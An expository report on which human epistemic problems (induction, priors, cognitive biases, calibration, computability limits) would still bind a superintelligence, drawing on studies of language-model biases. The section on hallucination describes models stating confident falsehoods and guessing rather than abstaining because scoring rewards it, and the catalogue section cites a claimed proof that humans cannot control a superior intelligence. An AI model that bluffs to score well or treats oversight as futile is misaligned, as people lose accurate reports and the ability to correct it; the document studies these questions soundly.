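# Which Human Epistemic Problems Would a Superintelligence Still Face?

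## What the question asks, and how to tell a structural limit from a lack of resources

Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, deals with problems that have different causes. Some arise because people forget, calculate slowly, measure coarsely and see only a small part of the world. Many philosophers and logicians have argued that others would affect any reasoner. For example, past evidence never guarantees the future, and some data fit several explanations. This distinction mattered little when humans were the only reasoners being considered, but it matters for a superintelligence, an artificial reasoner far beyond human ability. A superintelligence would escape problems that come only from slow brains and poor instruments, but greater intelligence may not help with those that come from the relation between evidence and conclusion.

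Long multiplication belongs to the first group. Multiplying two thousand-digit numbers by the school method takes a million single-digit products, plus many additions. A person who managed one product a second would need more than eleven days without sleep, and would almost certainly make a mistake. A laptop finishes in a fraction of a second. Every step follows from the rules of arithmetic, so the person lacks only time, memory and steadiness, and for any given pair of numbers the difficulty approaches zero as machines improve.

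Better tools can strengthen, but not fully justify, the inference that the sun will rise tomorrow because it has risen every day so far. An astronomer with orbital mechanics and a model of the sun's interior has better grounds for it than a farmer who has counted mornings. But astronomers learned those laws from past observations, and the laws will hold tomorrow only if the world keeps behaving as it has. Raye's essay *Universal Limits on Intelligence* gives the classic argument that deduction cannot prove this assumption, because a different tomorrow involves no contradiction, and that past success cannot prove it without assuming it.

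Norton's *A Demonstration of the Incompleteness of Calculi of Inductive Inference* gives a reason to doubt that the farmer and the astronomer merely lack a formula for how strongly past sunrises support future ones. Norton proves that no non-trivial calculus of inductive inference is complete, where a complete calculus would capture every fact about inductive support within some domain of propositions. Something therefore has to come from outside the calculus. The sunrise is not doubtful in practice, but a faster computer does not remove the assumption behind the inference.

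### Superintelligence and its tools

In this report, a superintelligence is a finite, physical reasoner that far exceeds humans, and large groups of human experts, across virtually all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of AI beyond human level, compares a superintelligence with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. By this standard, a superintelligence reliably beats the experts and needs a tenth of the time or less.

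Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, define superintelligence more generously, allowing arbitrarily high cognitive ability and arbitrarily large computation and memory, limited only by the laws of physics. That definition suits a search for limits, because whatever stops their superintelligence also stops anything weaker. It is a poor guide to what a real system will achieve, since a real system may never have those resources.

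*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Herbert Simon's 1955 description of human rationality as a crude approximation to the ideal because of people's limited powers of computation and prediction. Neither Simon nor later literature treated those limits as a lack of intelligence, and AI researchers use "superintelligence" to mean much more than computational ability. The list of resources that can improve therefore has to be broad: computation, memory, time, data, instruments, copies of oneself and better algorithms.

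For digital systems, several of these grow with the hardware. Genewein and colleagues point to faster input and output, faster internal processing, larger working memory, the ability to move to a new computer, exact copying of a system with everything it has learned, and the pooling of experience among copies. They estimate that effective compute (the product of hardware, spending and algorithmic efficiency) grows roughly tenfold a year, which would come to a factor of ten billion over a decade if the trend lasted. Data and instruments don't scale in the same way, because someone has to build the telescope, and an experiment on ageing in mice has to wait for the mice to age.

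### Ideal reasoners

Philosophers and computer scientists often ignore hardware and imagine a reasoner without some human limit. Any problem the reasoner still faces cannot come from that limit.

The oldest of these figures is Laplace's demon. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the situation of every object at one instant, and can analyse all of it. In the translation that Heninger and Johnson quote, "nothing would be uncertain" for this intelligence, in the past or the future.

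The logically omniscient Bayesian has no such view of the world. It knows every logical consequence of what it believes, but it has to learn from evidence like anyone else. It starts from a prior, the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before the evidence in question. When evidence E arrives, it updates: it replaces the prior probability of each hypothesis H with a posterior probability, which it works out by Bayes' rule:

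P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is its probability averaged over all the hypotheses. Bayes' rule determines how to update a prior, but not which prior to start with. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and a reasoner gives "two-headed" a prior of 1 in 100. A two-headed coin is certain to land heads ten times in a row, while a fair one has a 1 in 1,024 chance, so seeing ten heads raises the posterior to about 91%. A reasoner with a prior of one in a million, applying the rule correctly to the same ten heads, ends at about 0.1%. After thirty heads, both are above 99.9%. But a reasoner who starts at exactly zero stays there whatever the coin does, because the rule multiplies by the prior.

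AIXI uses this kind of updating to choose actions. Genewein and colleagues treat it as the theoretical upper end of machine intelligence, which they call universal AI. Its hypotheses are all the computable environments, meaning those that some program can work out in a finite number of steps. It gives simpler environments a higher prior, updates on what it observes, and chooses the actions with the highest expected long-run reward. No other agent does better on average under that prior, though another may well do better in a particular environment. AIXI is incomputable, so real programs can only approximate it.

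Each of these idealisations hides some problems and exposes others. Laplace's demon already knows the laws of nature, so it doesn't help us ask whether anyone could learn them. The omniscient Bayesian multiplies thousand-digit numbers without effort, which hides how much computation arithmetic takes. We can safely use these idealisations only to infer limits. If even AIXI needs a prior, a superintelligence will need one too, but AIXI's successes don't show that a finite machine could achieve the same.

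### A test

To tell whether a problem is a structural limit or a resource limit, we can first specify a class of reasoners, such as all finite ones, all computable ones, or all those with only a certain kind of data. We can then improve one tool at a time, hold the rest fixed, and check whether the problem vanishes, shrinks or stays. It is a resource limit if it shrinks towards nothing as some tool improves, and a structural limit if it remains for every reasoner in the class however much the tools improve.

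Suppose an instrument records only the sum of two whole numbers, and the reading is 7. The numbers could be 3 and 4, or 2 and 5. A faster computer could list the possible pairs sooner, but neither it nor a million more readings of the same sum could show which pair is correct. A second instrument that measures one of the numbers separately could. The limit is therefore structural for reasoners who have only the sum, but is a lack of resources for those who can build the second instrument. A claim that a superintelligence "could never know" something is unclear unless it specifies which of these situations the superintelligence is in.

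Limits can shrink at very different rates as resources grow. Heninger and Johnson discuss chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially with time. They point out that measuring the starting state more precisely brings only logarithmic returns, because each further day of forecast requires multiplying the precision again. The forecast does improve, but the precision required soon exceeds what any instrument can provide.

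One weakness of the test is that some problems can be solved only with two tools together. For example, a sharper telescope is useless without the computing power to process its images. So a problem that remains after trying each tool alone may not be structural. Showing that it is requires an argument that covers every combination of tools, and in practice that argument is usually a theorem.

The order of the words matters in such theorems. "Some problem defeats every reasoner" is a much stronger claim than "for every reasoner, some problem defeats it". The sum of 7 illustrates the stronger claim, since the same question defeats everyone who has only that reading. The back of one's own head illustrates the weaker claim, since nobody can see their own directly, but a person standing behind them can. Incompleteness and the halting problem, the best-known results on self-reference, have the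 weaker form.

*Dual Computational Horizons* (2025), a preprint on incompleteness and chaos, argues that an agent whose reasoning is computable and whose forecasts have finite precision cannot, in general, work out how far ahead it can predict. It classes such limits as "structural rather than architectural". Even if the argument is sound, it concerns what each agent can find out about itself, so a more powerful agent might still work out a weaker one's limit. Raye objects that cooperating superintelligences are still part of the world they reason about, so the group inherits the limit. That seems right, but the group's unanswerable question is a different one, and the group may be able to answer the question that stumped the single member.

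### What "the same in kind" can mean

The claim that a superintelligence would face some human problem unchanged in kind can mean at least three things: the same theorem applies to humans and the superintelligence, the problem is difficult for both for the same reason, or the practical burden is as heavy for both. One of these can easily be true while another is false.

Suppose a sealed program has 40 yes-or-no inputs, responds to exactly one combination, and gives no hints when a guess is wrong. Anyone who can only try combinations one at a time may need to try all 2⁴⁰ of them, about 1.1 trillion, because each failure rules out only one. This short proof applies to a person and a superintelligence alike, and the difficulty has the same source for both, the missing feedback. But the burden is far from equal, since a person who tries one combination a second may need about 35,000 years, while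 a machine that tries a trillion a second needs about one second.

With 100 inputs the same machine may need 40 billion years. The factor of ten billion from the compute extrapolation above would bring that down to about four years, which is impressive, but it would be used up again by the time the program had 33 more inputs. (A quantum computer can query many combinations in superposition and needs only about the square root of the number of tries. It falls outside the stated class, which is one more reason to state it.)

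A theorem can apply to a reasoner without explaining the mistakes that reasoner makes. No program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop, and if human reasoning is computable, the same limit applies to human programmers. But when a programmer misjudges fifty lines of code at the end of a long day, the cause is usually tiredness. A superintelligence would judge those fifty lines correctly, although the theorem would still apply to it.

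Here, problems are "the same in kind" if they share a source. This reading is the most useful for comparing humans with a superintelligence because it explains why one argument covers both. The size of the burden on each is a separate question. The burdens are similar in size only where extra ability helps little. Heninger and Johnson describe two such situations: tasks like tic-tac-toe, which humans already do almost perfectly, and tasks with a "low ceiling", which are so hard that even a superintelligence does them badly.

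### Proven, conjectured and practical limits

Limits also differ in how firmly they are established. A proven limit follows from a theorem with stated premises. A conjectured limit rests on an unproved hypothesis or on past failure. A limit is merely practical when nothing rules out a task in principle but no feasible effort would accomplish it.

Hossenfelder (2010), in *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, similarly sorts physicists' reasons for doubting progress into no-go theorems, arguments for practical impossibility, and long effort without result. Her example of a practical impossibility is detecting a single graviton, the hypothetical particle of gravity. A detector the size of Jupiter would not register one in the lifetime of the universe, and any improvement would make the detector collapse into a black hole.

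Long failure is the weakest of these grounds. The Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, went unproved for 167 years. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later. The proof runs to 17 million lines of code, so the amount of work required may have been part of the obstacle.

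A conjecture that a whole field relies on can also turn out to be false. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which says that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2ᶜⁿ. In October 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic published algorithms, found by their models, that need less. Up to a constant, the exponent is n·log log n/√(log n), which eventually drops below any fixed fraction of n. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the long-running blog Computational Complexity, says it is safe to assume that the hypothesis is false, though its author had not verified the proof himself. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), the complexity theorist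 Ryan Williams, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis, said that he felt vindicated. He, Impagliazzo and Paturi were then helping to organise an independent review.

The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis did less damage than one might expect. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, take the refutation as settled and rely instead on a weaker conjecture from 1990. Under that conjecture, no algorithm solves the general satisfiability problem for inputs of length L in time 2 to the power L⁰·⁹⁹, or L to any other fixed power below 1. The new algorithms are consistent with it, and many of the lower bounds that researchers had derived from the exponential time hypothesis survive with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. The practical limit on solving 3-SAT did not change either. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*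 (2026) estimates, using only the main terms of the running time, that no algorithm of this family gains anything on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, while the observable universe holds only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

Proven limits are conditional because, as Hossenfelder writes, "no proof is ever better than its assumptions". A proof concerns mathematical objects, and observation can support, but never verify, the claim that those objects match the real world. She concludes that nobody can ever know for certain that an impossibility is fundamental. For theorems about computation, the assumption open to doubt is that the reasoner is computable. Genewein and colleagues call it widely accepted, though not undisputed, that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can simulate every finite physical process; the physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that consciousness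 may require incomputable physics. Hossenfelder's argument weakens these limits less than it weakens limits in physics, because they hold without exception if the reasoner is computable, and anyone who doubts them knows exactly which assumption to dispute.

Raye's essay shows what goes wrong without these labels. Raye claims that none of the limits the essay lists could be overcome with more intelligence. But the list includes both Rice's theorem, a proven result about what programs can determine about other programs, and P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. Raye does write "if P≠NP", so the conclusion about the whole list should state the same condition.

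### Two existing catalogues

Genewein and colleagues collect the fundamental limitations of superintelligence under six headings:

| Limitation | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light, the minimum energy for erasing information, the maximum speed of computation, the maximum information in a finite region |
| Real time | Experiments that no sufficiently precise simulation can replace run at the world's own pace; large simulations take time too |
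| Physical manipulation | Some logically possible arrangements of matter cannot exist in finite space or with finite energy; building the others takes time and energy |
| Ignorance, observability and controllability | Incomplete knowledge and the finite precision of measurement |
| Complexity theory | Problems that are too costly to solve, although the bounds often concern only the worst case |
| Logic | Incompleteness and the halting problem |

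Physics, real time and manipulation limit the tools a reasoner can have, while ignorance, complexity and logic limit what it can do with them, however large they are. Genewein and colleagues caution that one cannot easily predict from such limits whether a concrete capability is out of reach for a superintelligence, such as "curing" ageing, simulating a full human brain, or restoring the pre-industrial climate and biodiversity. In complexity theory, for example, approximate solutions often work well with far less computation than the worst-case bound. Anyone who wants to argue from complexity theory that ageing has no cure would therefore first have to show that a cure requires exact solutions to the hard cases, which the table does not establish.

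*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) traces most impossibility theorems to a mismatch in size between what a reasoner has and what it has to cover, and distinguishes five mechanisms. In deduction, some true statements cannot be proved. In induction, a reasoner has to select among a possibly infinite set of models using finite experience. Indistinguishability arises when the process that produced the data merged different causes, as when numbers add up to 7 and cannot be recovered from the sum alone. Tradeoffs arise when several aims cannot all be maximized at once, as in Arrow's theorem on voting. Intractability covers solutions that exist but require too many resources, and includes asymptotic limits, limits from physics, and human-centred limits such as a proof too long for any person to survey.

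These mechanisms get different results under the test. Human-centred intractability is a resource limit. More data of the same type does not remove indistinguishability, but a new instrument may. The limit on induction depends on what the reasoner assumes, since learning becomes possible once one imposes some structure on the problem. The deductive limits apply to every computable reasoner, but much of their force comes from requiring complete certainty. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that impossibilities become much less strict once uncertain inference is allowed. Tradeoffs are mostly conflicts between aims, which more knowledge does not resolve.

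Their survey also records whether anyone has proved each result, and some entries include conditions that narrow the result considerably. The proof that humans cannot control a superior intelligence works only "under degenerate conditions", and it would also show that an agent cannot control itself. According to another theorem, people cannot precisely and consistently predict the actions of a superhuman system. Brcic and Yampolskiy observe that its proof does not define "superhuman" or rule out occasional predictions that are imperfect but precise enough, and they ask how much predictability, short of perfection, would suffice.

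## Human reasoning errors that better tools can remove

People can keep only a few things in mind at once, forget most of what they read, and make mistakes in long calculations. *Less is More* (2025), a paper on the limits of natural intelligence, attributes the small working memory to the brain's limited energy supply. Notebooks and calculators already make up for much of this. A superintelligence would still have a finite memory and would have to choose what to keep, but it would not lose track partway through a calculation.

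Cognitive biases are harder to classify. They are systematic errors that push judgments in a predictable direction, so averaging repeated judgments does not remove them. In base-rate neglect, people ignore how common something is in general when they judge a particular case. In anchoring, their estimates shift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. In motivated reasoning, they scrutinize evidence less when it supports what they want to believe. Poor calibration is a mismatch between confidence and accuracy, as when someone is right on only 60% of the answers they felt 90% sure of. Tools exist for all of these, but more computing power is often not the right one.

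### A base-rate problem

Suppose that 1% of people have a condition. A test detects it in 90% of those who have it and gives a false alarm in 10% of those who don't. How likely is it that someone who tests positive has the condition?

A person who neglects the base rate and goes by the detection rate alone will answer 90%. Bayes' rule gives a very different answer:

0.01 × 0.90 / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.009 / 0.108 ≈ 8.3%

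The result is easier to see with counts of people. Of 10,000 people, 100 have the condition and 90 of them test positive. Of the other 9,900, 990 also test positive. So only 90 of the 1,080 positive results are correct. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), which uses these same numbers to test AI models, cites many experiments in which people often neglect base rates stated as probabilities but do better with such counts, called "natural frequencies". Better notation helps here, but a calculator alone would not, because someone who overlooks the base rate will also leave it out of the calculation.

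The 1% is the prior here, and it depends on the group. If the person belongs to a group in which 10% have the condition, the same test result means a 50% chance that they have it. Somebody has to decide which group is relevant, and that choice is one of the prior assumptions that every learner needs.

Better reasoning removes the bias but not the uncertainty about whether this person is ill. A superintelligence that knew only these numbers would also say 8.3%, and it would need more evidence to improve on that estimate. If the tests err independently, a second positive result would raise the probability to 45%, and a third to 88%.

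### Why the need for shortcuts remains

Resource-rational analysis, an approach that the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed, offers an explanation of why people have biases at all. It looks for the best way of thinking for a mind that has to pay for its own computation. The researcher specifies the problem, the mental operations available and what each one costs, then finds the procedure with the highest value of

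expected benefit of the answer − cost of computing it

and compares it with what people actually do. Where the two match, the bias is the price of a sensible shortcut.

Anchoring fits this account well. Suppose someone's anchor is 40 units off the truth, and each adjustment halves the remaining error but takes effort worth 3 units of error. The first three adjustments are worth making because they remove 20, 10 and 5 units. The fourth would remove only 2.5, so the person should stop, still 5 units from the truth on the anchor's side. A machine whose adjustments each take effort worth only 0.001 units should make 15 of them, which leaves an error of about 0.001. The bias shrinks as adjustments take less effort, as we would expect if it comes from limited resources, but it reaches zero only if they take no effort at all.

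Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, extends this way of thinking to human intelligence as a whole, which he derives from three limits:

- **Time.** A person has less than a million hours of experience to learn from, so people need to learn from few examples, and that requires strong leanings towards some conclusions before the data arrive.
- **Computation.** Each person has one brain of fixed capacity, so people break problems into subgoals and reuse partial solutions.
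- **Communication.** Nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another, so people rely on language, teaching and institutions.

Machines need not share these limits. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, learned from over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A person speaking without a break would need more than 5,000 years to say that many. Machines can also copy information exactly, which removes the limit on communication. Griffiths concludes that an intelligent system under different constraints may well lack traits we associate with human intelligence.

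Griffiths's example of the Rubik's cube shows how much human and machine solutions can differ. A computer can unscramble any cube in 20 moves or fewer, using an enormous lookup table. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves, but their method fits in a booklet and has recognisable stages, such as finishing one side first. The computer can skip those stages only because the cube is a small problem. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no table could cover them. Because exact inference is also often intractable, even a superintelligence would need shortcuts, though probably not the human ones. Griffiths reports that Go experts already find some machine play alien, because they cannot identify the goals behind particular moves. Every shortcut gives poor answers in some cases, so we should expect a superintelligence to lack particular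 human biases but to have others that nobody has catalogued yet.

Motivated reasoning fits this account less neatly, because it depends on what the reasoner wants as well as on how much effort thinking takes. *BASIL* (2025), a study of sycophancy in language models, lists it alongside base-rate neglect among the influences that pull people away from Bayesian updating. Extra ability may even make it worse, since a clever person who wants a drug to work can think of better objections to an unfavourable trial. It helps to have a reasoner with no stake in the answer, or to fix the procedure before the results come in. Motivated reasoning is not a structural limit by the previous section's test, because a disinterested reasoner avoids it, but a superintelligence would not avoid it merely by being fast.

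### Do AI models show human biases?

Language models provide some evidence about which biases disappear as machines improve. They do not get tired, but they learned from text that people wrote.

Base-rate neglect has declined the most clearly. According to *CogBias* (2026), a 2024 study found that GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as humans do. In late 2026 Jhang tested six model configurations, from the small Qwen3-8B to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on newly written problems like the one above, with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30% and the numbers laid out in tables. When asked for a single answer, all six came close to the Bayesian one. In a follow-up pilot with only four problems per condition, Jhang embedded the numbers in stories, and Qwen3-8B missed the correct probability by about 30 percentage points on average. GPT-4o mini, an older small model, missed by 11. A prompt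 that focused GPT-4o mini on the updated probability cut its error to 6 points, while asking for five weighted estimates raised it to 19. So the remaining difficulty seems to be picking out the right numbers and combining them, since the arithmetic is easy.

The conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, has also declined, although the evidence needs careful interpretation. Jhang cites an experiment in which 18.8% of GPT-5's judgments committed the fallacy, against 58.5% of human ones. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports it in 0% to 10% of cases for five recent models. It also tested another rule of probability, that a judged probability should keep moving in one direction as the relevant dose increases. The same models broke that rule in 28% to 33% of cases, so doing well on one well-known test evidently does not make a model's judgments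 coherent in general.

Some of that success may come from familiarity with the test. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave a model called Jev the original conjunction problem, which asks whether a person is more likely to have a certain job or to have that job and belong to an activist group. Jev was right in all 500 responses, but wrong in all 500 on an edited version with the same logic, so it had probably not learned the rule. Perfect scores on textbook examples are therefore weak evidence that a model is free of human biases.

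The evidence on anchoring is mixed. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025), AI agents negotiated prices, with sellers instructed to use anchors. The models showed the bias, but reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, showed less of it. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) found no such benefit. It compared reasoning models from four families with non-reasoning counterparts, or with the same model with its reasoning switched off. The comparison used 30 decision problems covering six biases, and 12,350 model calls. The score measures how far an irrelevant change to the problem moves the answer, as a share of the answer scale, and is positive if the answer moves in the same direction as people's answers would.

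Anchoring averaged +0.16 and was positive in all seven models. Reasoning models were no less biased overall than their non-reasoning counterparts, and bias did not reliably fall as models used more reasoning tokens. Instructing models to restate the numbers in the prompt lowered anchoring slightly on all five anchoring problems, but with so few problems the effect was not statistically significant. No model averaged more than about 1,600 tokens per answer in any setting, so Kraishan's result is a reason to doubt that a little more reasoning removes anchoring, but it provides little evidence about the effect of much more.

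In Jhang's anchoring test, which openly presents the anchor as the output of a random-number generator, the model itself appears to be the larger factor. On an index where 0 means no influence and 1 means that estimates move as far as the anchor does, Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95 and the larger gpt-oss-120b about 0.04. Part of the improvement may come from knowledge, because some of the strongest models could already answer many of the questions correctly and so didn't need an anchor.

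The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) names three sources of the remaining biases: human text that reflects human errors, architectures that make the order of information matter regardless of the data, and training on the approval of human raters who are biased themselves. None of the experiments above isolates how much each source contributes to anchoring. Simple imitation cannot explain everything, because the models in Kraishan's study reversed the human framing effect (−0.34). They took risks when a choice was described in terms of gains and avoided them when it was described in terms of losses, whereas people tend to do the opposite. Kraishan hypothesizes that training for "rational" answers may have overshot.

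A superintelligence could inherit a human bias without sharing its cause. People may anchor because adjusting an initial estimate takes effort, while a machine may anchor because it learned from their writing. In that case, more computing power would not necessarily remove the machine's bias, but better training might.

### Calibration and confident falsehoods

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance. People can improve their calibration by recording their forecasts and checking them against what happened. Language models sometimes show poor calibration by stating plausible falsehoods with full confidence, which AI researchers call hallucination.

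Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace the problem to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to match the distribution of a large body of text. They assume that the text contains no errors at all. They then relate two tasks, generating statements and classifying a given statement as valid or invalid. The test for the classifier is half valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half errors drawn at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The result is

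err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of generated statements that are false, err_iiv is the share of "is it valid?" questions that the classifier gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The miscalibration term δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total that the training text gives them. If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time and the last two terms are 1% each, at least 18% of the generated statements are false.

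The proof covers the classifier's two kinds of mistake. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with probability above 1/|E|, at least twice the statement's share of the test. If the classifier rejects a true statement, the model has given too little probability to a statement that belongs in the training text. Calibration means that the model's total probability for statements below the threshold must roughly match their total in the training text. True statements can account for only a small part of that total, at most |V|/|E|, so the rest goes to false ones.

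A model cannot learn to tell true statements from false ones when the facts follow no pattern. It can learn the patterns of spelling, but it cannot infer a person's birthday from their name. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues show that the hallucination rate after this first stage should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from an estimate by Alan Turing. If many items in a sample appear only once, many others probably do not appear at all. The theorem assumes that the correct answers are random and independent of one another, which fits birthdays much better than physics.

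This theorem uses "calibration" in a narrow sense, to mean a match between the model's output and the training text. A reasoner who says that each of 365 dates has the same small probability is well calibrated as a forecaster and has asserted nothing false. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the updated version of the work, accepts that a model which has learned not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in the narrow sense. The bound therefore applies to systems that imitate text, which a superintelligence need not do.

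Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage it. If a correct answer earns one point and both errors and "I don't know" earn nothing, even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday beats silence. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two of its models on a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
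| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The first model scores higher on accuracy alone, even though it makes almost three times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for errors in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses L points, a model should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. When they tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all four scored below zero at both penalties, so each would have done better by never answering. The models adjusted to the penalties, but not nearly enough. Having a model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed reduced errors, but it also cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, which gives developers a reason not to use this check under ordinary scoring.

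### Is hallucination inevitable?

OpenAI argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when uncertain. The theorems showing that hallucination is inevitable do not refute this argument, because their definition of hallucination differs from OpenAI's.

A 2024 theorem by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which the birthday result extends, sets a minimum hallucination rate for calibrated models. *Innovation* (2026) points out that their framework defines a "fact" as a statement that the source of the training documents can produce. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it said something absent from Wikipedia, even if it were true, and every discovery by a superintelligence would be a hallucination. The theorem therefore cannot show that a superintelligence must say false things.

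*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a computability theorem by Xu and colleagues. It states that for any set of models that a program could list one after another, there is a computable "truth" on which every model in the set gets at least one answer wrong. One can construct such a truth by making it differ from the first model's answer on one question, from the second model's on another, and so on. The theorem assumes that the truth may be any computable function, and it counts every mismatch as a hallucination, including "I don't know". It also has the weaker form described in the previous section, "for every reasoner, some problem". Since the truth is computable, a model outside the set could get it entirely right.

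Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, treats a model's internal components as bidders who compete to shape the answer. When all of them contest a fact they share, no method of combining their reports can at once be truthful, avoid adding confidence of its own, involve every relevant component and give the best available answer. This obstacle disappears if the components do not compete in this way. Karpowicz proves excess confidence relative to the components under a chosen accounting rule, and he says explicitly that the answer may still be correct.

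However, a system that abstains may fail to give an answer that exists, and computability theory shows that a system that never errs cannot entirely avoid this. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) notes that a system can avoid all hallucination by abstaining on every question, and examines how large a range of questions a system can be guaranteed to answer correctly without ever being wrong. Take programs that either print "yes" or "no" and stop, or run forever, and ask which word a given program will print. A computable system that always responds in finite time and is never wrong must sometimes say "I don't know" about a program that does print an answer. A superintelligence could abstain on fewer of these programs than a human would, but if it is computable, it would still have to abstain on some.

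## Induction: why evidence alone never selects a generalisation

An inductive inference goes from observed cases to unobserved ones, as when someone who has eaten nourishing bread for years expects the next loaf to nourish them. A superintelligence that avoided every bias in the previous section would still have to make inferences like this one. In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that no reasoning supports them.

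### Hume's argument, premise by premise

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs the argument from eight premises, given here in slightly simplified form:

1. Every argument is either demonstrative, meaning that it uses reasoning alone, or probable, meaning that it relies on experience.
2. The inference about bread presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones (the uniformity principle).
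3. A demonstrative argument establishes only conclusions whose denial is a contradiction.
4. Denying the uniformity principle is not a contradiction.
5. Any probable argument for the uniformity principle presupposes it.
6. An argument may not presuppose its own conclusion.
7. Without an argument for the principle, no chain of reasoning leads from the past loaves to the next one.
8. Without such a chain of reasoning, the inference is not justified.

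Premises 3 and 4 rule out a demonstrative argument for the principle, and premises 5 and 6 rule out a probable one. Premise 1 leaves no other kind, so there is no argument for the principle. The last two premises then imply that the inference about bread is unjustified.

None of the premises refers to human memory, speed or senses. Most concern the relation between arguments and conclusions. Premises 6 and 8 set a standard for justification. Philosophers dispute both premises, and some defend circular arguments for the most basic rules of inference. But if the standard is too strict for humans, it is also too strict for a superintelligence.

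Hume supports premise 4 by observing that we can clearly conceive of a change in the course of nature, but what people can conceive depends partly on their abilities. Someone can imagine that a certain thousand-digit number is prime when it isn't, and a superintelligence would find the contradiction. But premise 4 doesn't have to rest on imagination. A programmer can write a simulated world whose laws change at step one million, and the program will run. Such a world is consistent, so greater intelligence will not uncover a contradiction in it.

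Hume's explanation of why people make these inferences anyway is specific to humans. He attributes them to custom or habit, a natural instinct that happens to serve us well. A superintelligence's tendencies would come from its design or training instead, but it would face the same difficulty if it tried to justify them.

One could ask only for a probable conclusion instead of a certain one. Suppose an urn contains white and black balls in an unknown proportion, and we draw one ball at a time and put it back. If every proportion is equally probable at the start, then after w white balls in N draws the probability that the next one is white is

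(w + 1) / (N + 2)

After 100 white balls in 100 draws, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 101/102, or about 99%, that the next ball will be white. This result follows mathematically from the assumptions that the proportion of white balls stays fixed, that the draws are independent and that all proportions are equally probable beforehand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have largely given up looking for an argument from reason alone that would single out one prior.

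### Grue

Someone who accepts that the future resembles the past still has to decide in which respects it does. A person who has been under 40 on every birthday so far has no reason to expect to be under 40 on every future birthday.

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman made this difficulty precise with an invented word. For some future date t, an object is "grue" if it is green and observed before t, or blue and not observed before t. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same rule of extrapolation therefore supports both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which predict different colours for every emerald first observed after t.

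The date in the definition of "grue" is not enough reason to reject it, because whether a colour word's definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which means blue if observed before t and green otherwise, would have to use a date to define "green", as "grue if observed before t and bleen otherwise".

Better instruments don't solve this problem either. A spectrometer can replace "green" with a wavelength of about 520 nanometres, but "520 nanometres before a future time t and 470 afterwards" fits every reading so far equally well. Waiting until t would test that hypothesis, but others with later dates would remain.

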